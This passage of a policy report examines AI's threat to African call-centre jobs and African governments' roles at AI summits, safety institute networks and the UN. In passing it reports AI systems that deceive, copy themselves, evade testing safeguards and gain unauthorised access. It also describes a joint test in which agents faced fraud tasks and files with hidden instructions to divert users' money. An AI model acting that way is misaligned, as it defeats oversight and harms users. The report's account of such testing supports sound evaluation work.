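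Growth therefore matters as much as automation to the number of jobs. Scott and colleagues put expected customer service growth at 24 per cent a year in their text but 12 per cent in a chart. If companies automated all of the 52 per cent of junior work that is exposed within five years, there would still be 41 per cent more junior jobs than at the start with 24 per cent growth, but 15 per cent fewer with 12 per cent growth. The study's conclusion that jobs will change more than they disappear depends heavily on which figure is right.

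Whitehead (2026), in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*, reports that AI is taking over routine calls in South Africa and leaving agents with harder problems that take longer to solve. This saves some jobs, though perhaps not for the school leavers who used to start on routine calls.

Companies can also automate too much. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, the work of 700 people. *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that the next year Klarna's chief executive admitted that cutting costs had hurt the service, and the company began hiring people again. Klarna's figures imply about 150 conversations per person per working day, five times Norah's target, so the assistant was probably handling mostly quick questions.

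### What an enquiry costs

Suppose an agent in Nairobi costs her employer $10 an hour, including her desk and supervision. The figure is invented, but it is within the range that *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) gives for Indian and Filipino agents. If she works a nine-hour shift like Norah's and answers 30 enquiries, each enquiry costs her employer $3.

Now suppose an AI system tries every enquiry first and passes the difficult ones to her. These take her twice as long as the average enquiry did, so they cost $6 each. The average cost is:

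cost per enquiry = AI charge + (share passed on × $6)

| AI charge per enquiry | 10% passed on | 30% passed on | 50% passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $1.10 | $2.30 | $3.50 |
| $1.50 | $2.10 | $3.30 | $4.50 |
| $3.00 | $3.60 | $4.80 | $6.00 |

At 50 cents, the system costs less than the agent's $3 as long as it passes on fewer than 42 per cent of enquiries. At $1.50, the limit falls to 25 per cent. Above $3, the system always costs more than the agent. The research firm Gartner expects generative AI to cost more than $3 per resolved enquiry by 2030, according to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, because data centres will cost more and AI companies will stop subsidising their prices. That would protect a lot of African jobs, but a government would be unwise to count on it because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing power.

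The calculation also leaves out the cost of wrong answers. If a chatbot misleads a customer and she leaves the bank, the bank loses far more than $3.

### Is better-paid work any safer?

Industry leaders often respond to the threat by saying that workers should move into more skilled work. Reshni Singh, who runs BPESA, wants South Africa to offer "higher-value services". Egypt's government points to chip design and software for cars. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) describes hopes that Kenyans will sell software, marketing, research and creative work directly to foreign clients, with AI helping each worker do more.

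The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI on this kind of work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The index measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, and about 21 per cent for the next best models in its comparison.

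An agent whose success rate rises from one project in 40 to two in five within thirteen months is a serious competitor. It still fails most of the time, so a client needs somebody to check its work, which may take a skilled person a while. The index covers only self-contained projects with a written brief, which leaves out much of what outsourcing firms sell, such as taking live phone calls, dealing with angry customers and running a company's payroll every month. It also doesn't measure whether a client would trust the agent with confidential files.

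The index is therefore a poor guide to Norah's job, but quite a good one to the jobs governments want workers like her to move into. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025 review) also reports high exposure among programmers and writers. In the Caribou and Genesis ratings, seniority protected people mainly because senior staff manage others and deal with clients. There are few such posts, so an industry can't promote all its junior staff into them.

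### Who is hiring in 2026?

Africa's large outsourcing industries are still growing. In 2025, South Africa's industry added its most jobs since 2018, and BPESA's *Business services job opportunities on the rise* says young people filled about 90 per cent of them. The outsourcing company TP plans 18,000 more jobs in Egypt over three years, according to ITIDA, and Concentrix wants to grow there from 24,500 people to 35,000 by 2028. Both companies could change these plans if AI improves faster than they expect.

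The Philippines is a useful comparison because its outsourcing industry is older and does a lot of routine call-centre work. Scott and colleagues cite an outsourcing adviser's estimate that AI could eliminate up to 300,000 Filipino jobs in five years. But in 2025 the industry added around 80,000 jobs, for a total of about 1.9 million, according to Daily Tribune (2026).

Kenya has had the clearest layoffs. In April, after losing a Meta contract, Sama cut jobs equal to about 3 per cent of the Kenyan industry's workforce, but Capital FM doesn't mention AI as a cause. The case shows how exposed a small industry is to one client's decision.

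AI's effect may be easier to see in jobs that companies never create. In October Singh said South Africa would probably add about 150,000 jobs by 2030, well short of the 500,000 target. She blamed several factors, including AI and a shift towards complex work that employs fewer people (Mzekandaba (2026), in *BPO sector unlikely to reach 500 000 jobs target*). Even the lower forecast requires 30,000 new jobs a year if it covers 2026 to 2030, more than the industry added in its best recent year.

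### Cheap labour or cheap expertise?

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz set out the pessimistic case in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). Poor countries have plenty of workers and little capital, so they export what takes a lot of labour. If machines can do that work cheaply, its price falls on the world market, and the countries that sell it become poorer relative to those that own the machines. A government can tax the winners within its own country to compensate the losers, but Kenya can't tax a company in San Francisco to compensate call-centre workers in Nairobi.

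Suppose the invented agent's British counterpart costs three times as much as she does, which fits the claim by Invest Kenya (2026) that costs in Kenya are 60 to 70 per cent lower than in America, Europe and Australia. Without AI, an enquiry costs $9 in Britain and $3 in Nairobi, so a British client saves $6 by moving the work. If AI handles 90 per cent of enquiries for 50 cents each, the totals fall to $2.30 in Britain and $1.10 in Nairobi. Kenya's lower wages then save the client only $1.20 per enquiry, and the work there takes four fifths fewer hours.

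The opposing argument is that AI makes expertise easier to obtain, which should help most where experts are scarce. An AI adviser should add more at a rural clinic in Chad that may have no specialists than at a London hospital that already has them. The economist David Autor has similarly argued that AI could let American workers without elite training do more expert work. Scott and colleagues cite a study of customer support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 per cent on average and 34 per cent among the less skilled. But when Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, those who were already doing well improved and those who were struggling did worse.

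Both arguments could be right. Farmers and patients might gain from cheap advice while the country loses its call centres, and the gains could outweigh the loss. But healthier patients don't bring in the dollars a country needs to pay for imported AI. Outsourcing firms could turn to customers nearby, including those who speak languages such as Oromo and Wolof, in which models are weaker. That would keep some people in work but earn far less abroad.

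### Is the pace of AI a development question?

If the threat is real, African governments have an economic reason to care how quickly frontier AI improves. If junior customer service jobs grow by 24 per cent a year, automating the exposed 52 per cent over five years would still leave 41 per cent more jobs than at the start. Automating the same share over two years would leave 26 per cent fewer. The number of jobs could later recover, but the people who had lost theirs would have to get by until then, and investors might not wait.

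Scott and colleagues reach a similar view using four scenarios. If progress is slow, workers have time to retrain. If it is rapid, Africa loses some of its share of the world market, although low wages might still win certain tasks if AI is expensive to run. If companies build artificial general intelligence, the industry "as it is known today" ends. In early 2025 the researchers thought the faster scenarios were unlikely to happen soon. That view was reasonable then but is harder to hold after the past year's results on freelance work.

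Slower progress in frontier AI wouldn't save every job, though. Companies can already buy models that are good enough for many routine enquiries, so the jobs of people who answer them would remain at risk even if nobody trained a better model. Slower progress would do more for accountants and software developers. But it would also delay better tools for clinics and schools, so a country with hardly any outsourcing might reasonably want a faster pace than Egypt, which has $5.2 billion in exports to protect.

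No African strategy seems to make this argument. The African Union lists lost jobs among the risks of AI, but its Continental Strategy doesn't link them to the speed of frontier development. Kenya's promised review of labour law would deal with the consequences at home. Researchers at AI4D come closer. They count lost jobs among safety risks and warn that global talks on AI safety may overlook economic effects because the major powers concentrate on technical dangers. An African negotiator who wanted those powers to discuss the pace of AI could start by raising the threat to call-centre jobs.

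## What have African governments done at global AI summits?

Governments have held four global AI summits since 2023, and some African states signed the main declaration at each one. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the first declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. More African states signed the later declarations, which contained much less about severe risk.

| Summit | African signatories | Severe risk in the text |
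|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Names chemical and biological weapons, and systems that evade human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, African Union Commission | Praises earlier work on safety but names no severe risk |
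| New Delhi, February 2026 | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania | None |

The Paris row uses the list that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published. Other lists differ slightly, and some omit South Africa. The New Delhi names come from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

Africa's share of the signatories has barely changed, because more countries from other regions have signed too. African states were 3 of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park (11 per cent) and 12 of the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi text (13 per cent), while they make up 28 per cent of UN members. Only Kenya and Rwanda are on all four lists of signatories. Nigeria, South Africa and the AU are not on the New Delhi list, but they may still have attended, since about 118 countries took part, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations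 adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

### What Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda agreed to

Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda signed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and Nigeria and Rwanda sent ministers to the summit (Condia, *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*). The signatories say they are especially concerned about AI risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they mention AI systems that don't do what people intend. They also welcome "development-orientated approaches", so the three African governments didn't have to choose between safety and development.

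Ministers went further six months later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They described models that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and models that could deceive people or copy themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

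The Seoul ministers also recognised their role in managing the risks of publicly available frontier models "in our respective jurisdictions". This role extends to countries that train no such models, because people in Lagos and Kigali use them.

Ministers from 27 countries issued the Seoul statement, but The Asia Business Daily counted only 19 countries at their session, so a country's name on the statement doesn't prove that its minister attended. The 19 included Rwanda, and also China, which isn't on the statement.

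The three governments have done little at home about frontier risk. Nigeria's risk framework isn't specific to frontier models, and Rwanda adopted its AI policy in April 2023, before the Bletchley summit. None seems to have passed a law on frontier models.

A Kenyan bill would create an independent AI Commissioner and put extra requirements on high-risk systems, according to EY (2026). It seems aimed mainly at AI in critical or high-impact settings, which could include a hospital chatbot. Such uses are quite different from the weapons and uncontrolled AI systems that ministers described in Seoul.

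### From safety to impact

The names of the summits show the change, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's AI Action Summit and then India's AI Impact Summit.

The Paris declaration commends the earlier summits' work on safety, but doesn't mention the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul. The only specific dangers it discusses under trust and safety are threats to "information integrity". It gives more space to access, jobs, energy and market concentration, and cites the AU's Continental Strategy.

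The words "risk" and "safety" don't appear in the New Delhi declaration. Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recommends industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks". Companies signed separate frontier commitments in New Delhi, but the governments' own text had become almost entirely about spreading AI.

This agenda is close to the AU's, and African and other developing countries had reason to like it, but that doesn't show that they moved the summits towards it. Kenya's technology envoy co-hosted a preparatory event in Nairobi in January 2026 with Microsoft Kenya and the UN Development Programme, among others. But in the High Commission of India in Nairobi's *HC's Speech during AI Summit Pre-event* (2026), India's envoy credits the idea to Wadhwani AI, an Indian organisation.

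African governments also set the agenda at two meetings of their own in 2025, both focused on development. Rwanda co-hosted a summit in Kigali that endorsed an Africa AI Council, which Wiaterek and colleagues expect to avoid heavy regulation. South Africa used its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to start an AI for Africa initiative, a voluntary platform for expanding the continent's computing power, skills and datasets.

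G20 leaders included the initiative in their Johannesburg declaration in November, at a summit the United States boycotted. President Donald Trump then said South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit, which the United States was to host. The platform is voluntary and needs members to offer money and chips, which South Africa will find harder to request from outside the summit.

The G20 initiative shows what South Africa wanted, but it came after the Paris summit, so it can't have caused the change there. More evidence supports the other explanation, that richer or larger countries changed the direction of the summits for their own reasons.

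France used the Paris summit to promote itself as a place to build AI, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment. France also wants African partners, and its government describes letters of intent to set up AI research clusters in Benin, Ghana, Morocco, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa. AFD, the French development agency, promotes a "third path" alongside the American and Chinese approaches.

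India was the first country in the Global South to host the summit, and it wanted investment too. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

The American government changed its position most openly. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that the United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris text. Both endorsed the New Delhi text a year later. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes American AI diplomacy as closely tied to selling American AI abroad.

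Washington's influence doesn't fully explain the shift, though. Ministers in Seoul had already put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety eight months before Trump returned to office, and France had planned most of its summit by the time he returned. The hosts probably set most of the agenda, and African governments had little reason to object. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had also signed the strongest text on severe risk, so they weren't refusing to discuss it. They seem to have been willing to sign whatever mix of safety and development the hosts proposed.

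### Kenya's seat among the safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. In the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of the European Union and ten countries, none of them African, agreed to cooperate on this work.

The United States brought the institutes together as an international network in San Francisco that November. NIST, the American standards agency, lists the initial members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only member that hadn't signed the statement in Seoul.

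Kenya was a fairly obvious choice for an African member of the network. President William Ruto had appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024, and Thigo already sat on a UN advisory body on AI. The United States had also made Kenya a major non-NATO ally in June. In San Francisco, Thigo said the network would foster "shared approaches to AI safety" so that all nations could benefit from innovation, according to Kenya News Agency.

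Thigo's office represents Kenya in the network. In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku writes that the office belongs to the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs, and calls it a diplomatic mission for emerging technologies. Most other members have an institute with technical staff.

### What Kenya has contributed

Kenya has taken part in joint tests, including the one in Kiswahili that found weaknesses in two open models. It made its most distinctive contribution in a later exercise on AI agents, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

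The testers checked whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. They gave each agent a task and a set of simulated tools, such as a program that pretends to send an email. An agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright and carried out no part of the fraud. Other tasks were innocent but had a trap in them, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to someone else. To pass these, an agent had to ignore the trap and still do the job.

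Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, and the tools to go with them. The testers adapted the rest from existing public datasets. Fraud is a sensible speciality for Kenya, where so much money moves by phone, and ten good tasks are useful to everyone in the network. But Singapore ran the tests, and the exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods.

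Kenya also seems to rely on people outside government. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) list Stephanie Kasaon, one of the contributors to the exercise, as working at the AI Action Lab. Seah and colleagues describe the participants as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", and Kenya presumably belongs in the second group.

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its new coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the group's evolving priorities. NIST writes about promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". Kenya, which had joined thirteen months earlier, remained a member, and the joint tests continued.

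Kenya was still a member when the network met in Seoul in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper around the meeting, but Kenya did not. The French paper would suit Kenya well because it covers what evaluators should do first when they are short of time, computing power and staff. It recommends starting with tests that need few resources and knowing in advance which decision the results will inform.

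### Does Kenya have a working institute?

Kenya doesn't seem to have a working AI safety institute as of late 2026. Orembo calls Kenya's membership of the network and its communications regulator's scheme for supervising new AI applications "encouraging first steps", but says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate and independently test imported frontier systems.

Kenya has instead been setting up committees and drafting rules. According to iAfrica, a government committee whose members' expertise includes AI safety aimed to finish a national AI policy by June 2026. At the end of that month, ministers set up a Standing Cabinet Committee on AI. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes its mandate as coordinating policy, promoting jobs and growth, and putting safeguards in place. In August, CIPESA was still asking for stronger human rights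 protections in the draft policy (Kambua, 2026, *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*). By September, the draft had not yet gone out for public comment.

Frontier risk does get some attention in Kenya. A lead writer of the International AI Safety Report presented its findings at Daystar University in September. Government security official Emmanuel Kata and the British High Commissioner took part. Kata said that AI's threats are growing as fast as the technology (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*).

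But when Kenyan officials talk about leading on AI safety, they often mean something other than frontier risk. Thigo is working on an AI safety declaration with Australia, Britain and others, and Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) says its particular focus is protecting children. The declaration could do a lot of good without giving Kenya anyone who can test a frontier model.

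In September, Kenya also signed a joint declaration on responsible AI and research directly with a developer, Anthropic, days after the company had named the country in a threat report, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*. Such an agreement could give Kenyan researchers access to models and technical help, but it can't replace independent testing because Anthropic would be helping to assess its own products.

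Opoku thinks other African countries should copy Kenya, and argues that they lack coordination rather than resources. He is right that an envoy with technical knowledge can win a country a place in important meetings fairly cheaply, but testing takes engineers, computing power and access to models, all of which cost money.

Wiaterek and colleagues wrote in May 2025 of "Africa's exclusion" from the network's discussions. That is an exaggeration, because Kenya had been a member for six months. But Kenya doesn't represent the other African states, and a warning that Thigo hears in Seoul may not reach a regulator in Accra. Wiaterek and colleagues want the Africa AI Council to convene a working group that could represent the continent at such meetings, which would help.

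### What keeps African governments away?

Attendance depends partly on whom the hosts invite. Britain kept the Bletchley summit small, so Ethiopia's absence doesn't show that it had no interest in frontier risk. The New Delhi summit was far more open, but most African states didn't endorse its declaration.

Governments are also short of specialists. Opoku says that countries without a technology envoy send generalist diplomats who lack the technical knowledge to influence the discussion. AFD reports that participants at a March 2026 workshop named skills shortages and weak institutions among the obstacles to developing AI. It also says African countries remain underrepresented in the writing of international standards.

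Visas have been a documented problem at AI research conferences. In 2018 Canada refused or delayed visas for dozens of researchers, many of them African, who had planned to attend NeurIPS in Montreal. The institutes' network held its 2025 meeting alongside NeurIPS in San Diego. Officials with diplomatic passports usually have less trouble with visas than doctoral students do, but the people who can discuss test methods are often not diplomats.

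Nobody seems to have published comparable evidence about travel costs or late invitations for the summits. Both are plausible obstacles, especially for small ministries. The network has met in San Francisco, Paris, San Diego and Seoul, which are all expensive to reach from Nairobi. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, which may be easier to attend because most African states already have diplomats there.

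Even Kenya depends heavily on one small office. Thigo has represented the country in the institutes' network, served on the UN advisory body, co-hosted India's event in Nairobi and worked on the child safety declaration. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* also lists him in a discussion on safe AI with researchers from South Africa and elsewhere. If he left, Kenya would keep its seat but could lose many of the contacts and much of the knowledge that make the seat useful.

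## How have African states voted and argued at the United Nations?

At the United Nations, African governments have mostly asked for money, skills and a say in AI governance. As a group they hardly mention severe AI risk. But the presidents of South Africa and Kenya called for controls on frontier models in September 2026, and many African states want binding limits on autonomous weapons.

Every member state can take part in the General Assembly and has one vote, whereas the host of an AI summit decides whom to invite. But governments seldom vote on AI in the Assembly, so much of the evidence about African positions comes from speeches.

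### How African states reach a joint position

The UN's 54 African members coordinate through the African Group. Their diplomats in New York agree on a common position, and one of them presents it for the whole group. Nearly all 54 states also belong to the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks together with China. The bloc's chair changes every year. Uganda held it in 2024, Iraq in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026.

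Negotiating as a bloc helps small missions, because a diplomat who covers trade, climate and AI for Malawi can rely on colleagues to follow the negotiations she can't. But members have to agree on the text, so joint statements include only what nearly all of them want. Every member wants funding, while fewer want to discuss biological weapons in a debate about development. Some members may therefore be concerned about severe risk even when a Group of 77 statement leaves it out.

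Most AI decisions at the UN pass by *consensus*. The chair asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares the text adopted. This leaves no list of the states in favour and doesn't show how much each one worked on the wording. A voting record exists only if a state asks for a vote, often to make its objection public.

| UN decision | For–against–abstaining | Some African positions |
|---|---|---|
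| American-led AI resolution, March 2024 | No vote | Morocco was an early co-sponsor |
| Chinese-led AI resolution, July 2024 | No vote | Group of 77 later praised it |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | No vote | Zambia co-led the negotiations |
| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | No vote | Group of 77 supported it |
| Autonomous weapons (committee), November 2025 | 156–5–8 | At least 17 in favour |
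| Scientific Panel's members, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | Tunisia abstained |
| Russian AI draft (committee), November 2026 | 79–57–47 | Burkina Faso co-sponsored, Zambia abstained |

### The two resolutions of 2024

The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe, secure and trustworthy systems that respect human rights and narrow the digital divide. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the resolution had more than 120 co-sponsors. China followed in July with a resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

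An African government could consistently support both 2024 resolutions, because each offered help with development. Co-sponsoring a resolution also requires very little of a government. Two years later, the Group of 77 was still citing the two resolutions together as landmarks.

Neither resolution covers military AI. Both are about using AI for development, so they provide little evidence of what African states think about catastrophic risk.

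### What the Global Digital Compact gave them

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital policy that world leaders adopted in September 2024. Zambia and Sweden led the negotiations, and Uganda chaired the Group of 77 that year.

A UN advisory body on AI had given developing countries a strong argument for inclusion. It found that 118 states, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Its proposals included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global AI fund.

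Governments agreed in the compact to create the panel and the dialogue, so every state can join the discussion. This was a gain for countries that had been left out of smaller groups. Governments did not agree to create the fund, and instead asked the UN Secretary-General to report on "innovative voluntary financing options". African states can therefore ask for money in the new forum, but no one is required to provide it.

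African states also took one of their clearest positions on record when the Assembly adopted the compact. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the wider agreement that the compact was attached to. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the motion carried by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Group was willing to oppose Russia to defend a deal its members had worked on.

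### Setting up the panel and the Dialogue

Governments took almost another year to agree on how the two bodies would work, and the Assembly adopted the bodies' terms by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate said the Group of 77 had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, but that nobody should mistake this for compromise on its core priorities, which he named as capacity-building and meaningful participation. His mention of flexibility suggests that the group had made some concessions.

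African states did get computing power into the resolution. It tasks the Dialogue with helping developing countries build high-performance computing capacity, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*. But the Dialogue can't make binding decisions. The institute compares it to the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which influences agendas and norms without regulating anyone.

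Research ICT Africa wants African delegations to coordinate their positions and insist on the AU's Continental Strategy as the reference point, so that they don't have to negotiate one by one with bigger powers. That would probably help on data and skills, but much less on severe risk, because the strategy contains no proposals on it for negotiators to put forward.

### Who voted for the panel's members?

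In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's forty members to three-year terms. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and it and Paraguay voted against the appointments. The US delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

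Tunisia abstained, departing from the position of the Group of 77, to which it belongs. The UN's account gives no reason for Tunisia's abstention. Ukraine also abstained, explaining that it had reservations about the Russian expert.

The 117 votes in favour look overwhelming, but 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't vote at all.

African members of the panel, such as the Burkinabè computer scientist Tegawendé Bissyandé, serve in a personal capacity, so their views on AI risk don't indicate their governments' positions. Still, African experts can now help decide which evidence the UN considers, whereas most African states did not attend the Bletchley summit.

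### The first Global Dialogue

More than 3,000 people attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That is far more countries than signed any of the summit declarations.

The Group of 77 (2026) told the meeting that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". It set out four priorities: permanent support for capacity-building, funding for that support, a Dialogue that produces practical partnerships, and better coordination within the UN. Six months earlier, in consultations on the Dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026) had made similar demands and also asked for technology transfer from richer countries.

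Counting words is crude, but in this case the result is hard to misread:

| Subject | January 2026 statement | July 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, excluding computing capacity | 4 | 12 |
| Financing | 2 | 5 |
| Computing | 0 | 2 |
| Weapons, catastrophe or loss of control | 0 | 0 |

(The first three rows count the words themselves, including "capacities" and "capacity-building". A phrase such as "financing options for capacity-building" counts in two rows.)

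The July statement has a short passage on safe and secure AI that mentions human oversight and safeguards against bias. The next sentence says that these principles must come with "concrete support" so that all countries can implement them. Safety thus becomes another reason for funding, which is a fair argument because a government without engineers can do little to oversee AI.

The Group also used the UN panel's preliminary report selectively. It welcomed the panel's evidence that computing power, data and expertise are highly concentrated, and said this confirmed what developing countries had been saying. It didn't mention the panel's warning about losing oversight of more autonomous systems.

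CADE, a civil society project, picks out themes from the co-chairs' summary that are much the same as the Group's. They include AI divides, infrastructure, human rights, children, cooperation, and investment in computing power, data and skills. Severe risk isn't on CADE's list, but a short notice could easily leave out something that delegates discussed.

### South Africa and Kenya in September 2026

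South Africa took a very different tone two months after the Dialogue, when President Cyril Ramaphosa spoke on 13 September to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes Egypt and Ethiopia. In his *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, he listed dangers that AI developers themselves were warning about. They included advanced cyber operations, help with biological weapons, and systems that "may become difficult for human beings to control".

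This is almost exactly the frontier safety agenda. Ramaphosa agreed with Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that AI companies should face outside checks and government authority, as airlines and drug companies do. He used the companies' warnings of catastrophe as a reason to regulate them, though critics suspect those warnings are self-serving.

He proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. He also wanted mandatory reporting of serious incidents and safeguards that get stronger as systems become more capable, along with simultaneous investment in developing countries' sovereign AI capacity (Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026)).

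On 21 September Ramaphosa and Kenya's president, William Ruto, were among the 22 leaders who first signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They called for:

- mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators with enough access to do their job;
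- shared reporting of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region;
- work at the UN on a possible international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The call that Ruto and Ramaphosa endorsed goes further than California's law, which relies mostly on disclosure. But it isn't binding, and the leaders of the United States, China and Britain were not among the first signatories. Only two of the 20 countries on the list are African, though others could join.

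South Africa's ambassador to the UN, Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, said his country wanted the General Assembly to commit to developing a global framework for AI. He cited "uncontrolled models" and "some rogue behaviour by AI systems" (Molobela, 2026, *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*). He also noted that technology companies themselves had called for AI development to slow down.

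The Assembly's president said 128 delegations had raised AI in that month's general debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier (Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026)). Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance* reports that several countries mentioned a potential loss of human control. It summarises South Africa's own request, evidently part of the same campaign, as the more familiar demand for an African role in AI research and governance.

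South Africa belongs to the Group of 77, whose July statement included none of this. Either the government's view changed quickly over the summer, or it already had concerns that the joint statement left out. The second seems at least as likely, so bloc statements may not fully reflect what their members think.

### The Russian draft

In November 2026 Russia put a draft resolution on AI governance to the Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and financial matters. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which is based on a UN press release. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives 42 abstentions. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Kommersant reported the result when it was still the evening of the 24th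 in New York.

Little in the text sounds radical. As EconoTimes describes it, the draft presents the UN as a forum where governments can discuss how civilian AI might help development, and it deals with support for the panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant adds that it calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Most of the dispute was about procedure, and about who had written it:

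| Country | Vote | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Text favours particular technologies and approaches |
| Ireland, for the EU | Against | Departs from an earlier commitment and pre-empts a separate UN process |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |
| Mexico | For | Wants respect for the existing mandates of the panel and Dialogue |
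| Zambia | Abstained | No secured funding for poorer countries to take part in the next Dialogue |

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the countries in favour wanted a digital future without diktat from certain states and corporations. That may be true of some of them, but not of Mexico, whose vote in favour was lukewarm.

Burkina Faso was the only African co-sponsor Kommersant named, alongside Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua. Its co-sponsorship was not very surprising, because its military government has moved close to Russia.

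The totals limit how many African states could have opposed the draft. If the EU's 27 members all voted against the draft, they and the nine other opponents that EconoTimes identifies account for 36 of the 57 votes against, leaving 21. Even if all 21 were African, 33 of the 54 African states would have voted for the draft, abstained or stayed away. The real number of African votes against is probably much smaller, because Western countries have many other allies.

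African states could easily account for a good share of the 47 abstentions on Russia's AI draft, so the vote does not show that Africa backed Russia. At the same meeting, 134 states voted for a resolution on trade and development, 55 more than voted for the AI draft. The 55 or more states that supported only the trade resolution were probably mostly developing countries.

Zambia's objection was practical. The second Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027, and a government that can't afford to send officials gains little from the right to attend. If sending three officials for a week costs, say, $15,000, doing so for 30 of Africa's poorest countries would cost $450,000, which is tiny for the AI industry and not much even for the UN. Preparing those officials to argue about AI would cost more. They would also need American visas, and Xinhua reports that the United States kept the Palestinian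 president, Mahmoud Abbas, from attending the Assembly for the second year in a row.

After committee approval, the draft still had to go to the full Assembly, which was due to consider it in December. The same 193 states vote there, so the result is usually similar, but governments can change their votes.

### Autonomous weapons and military AI

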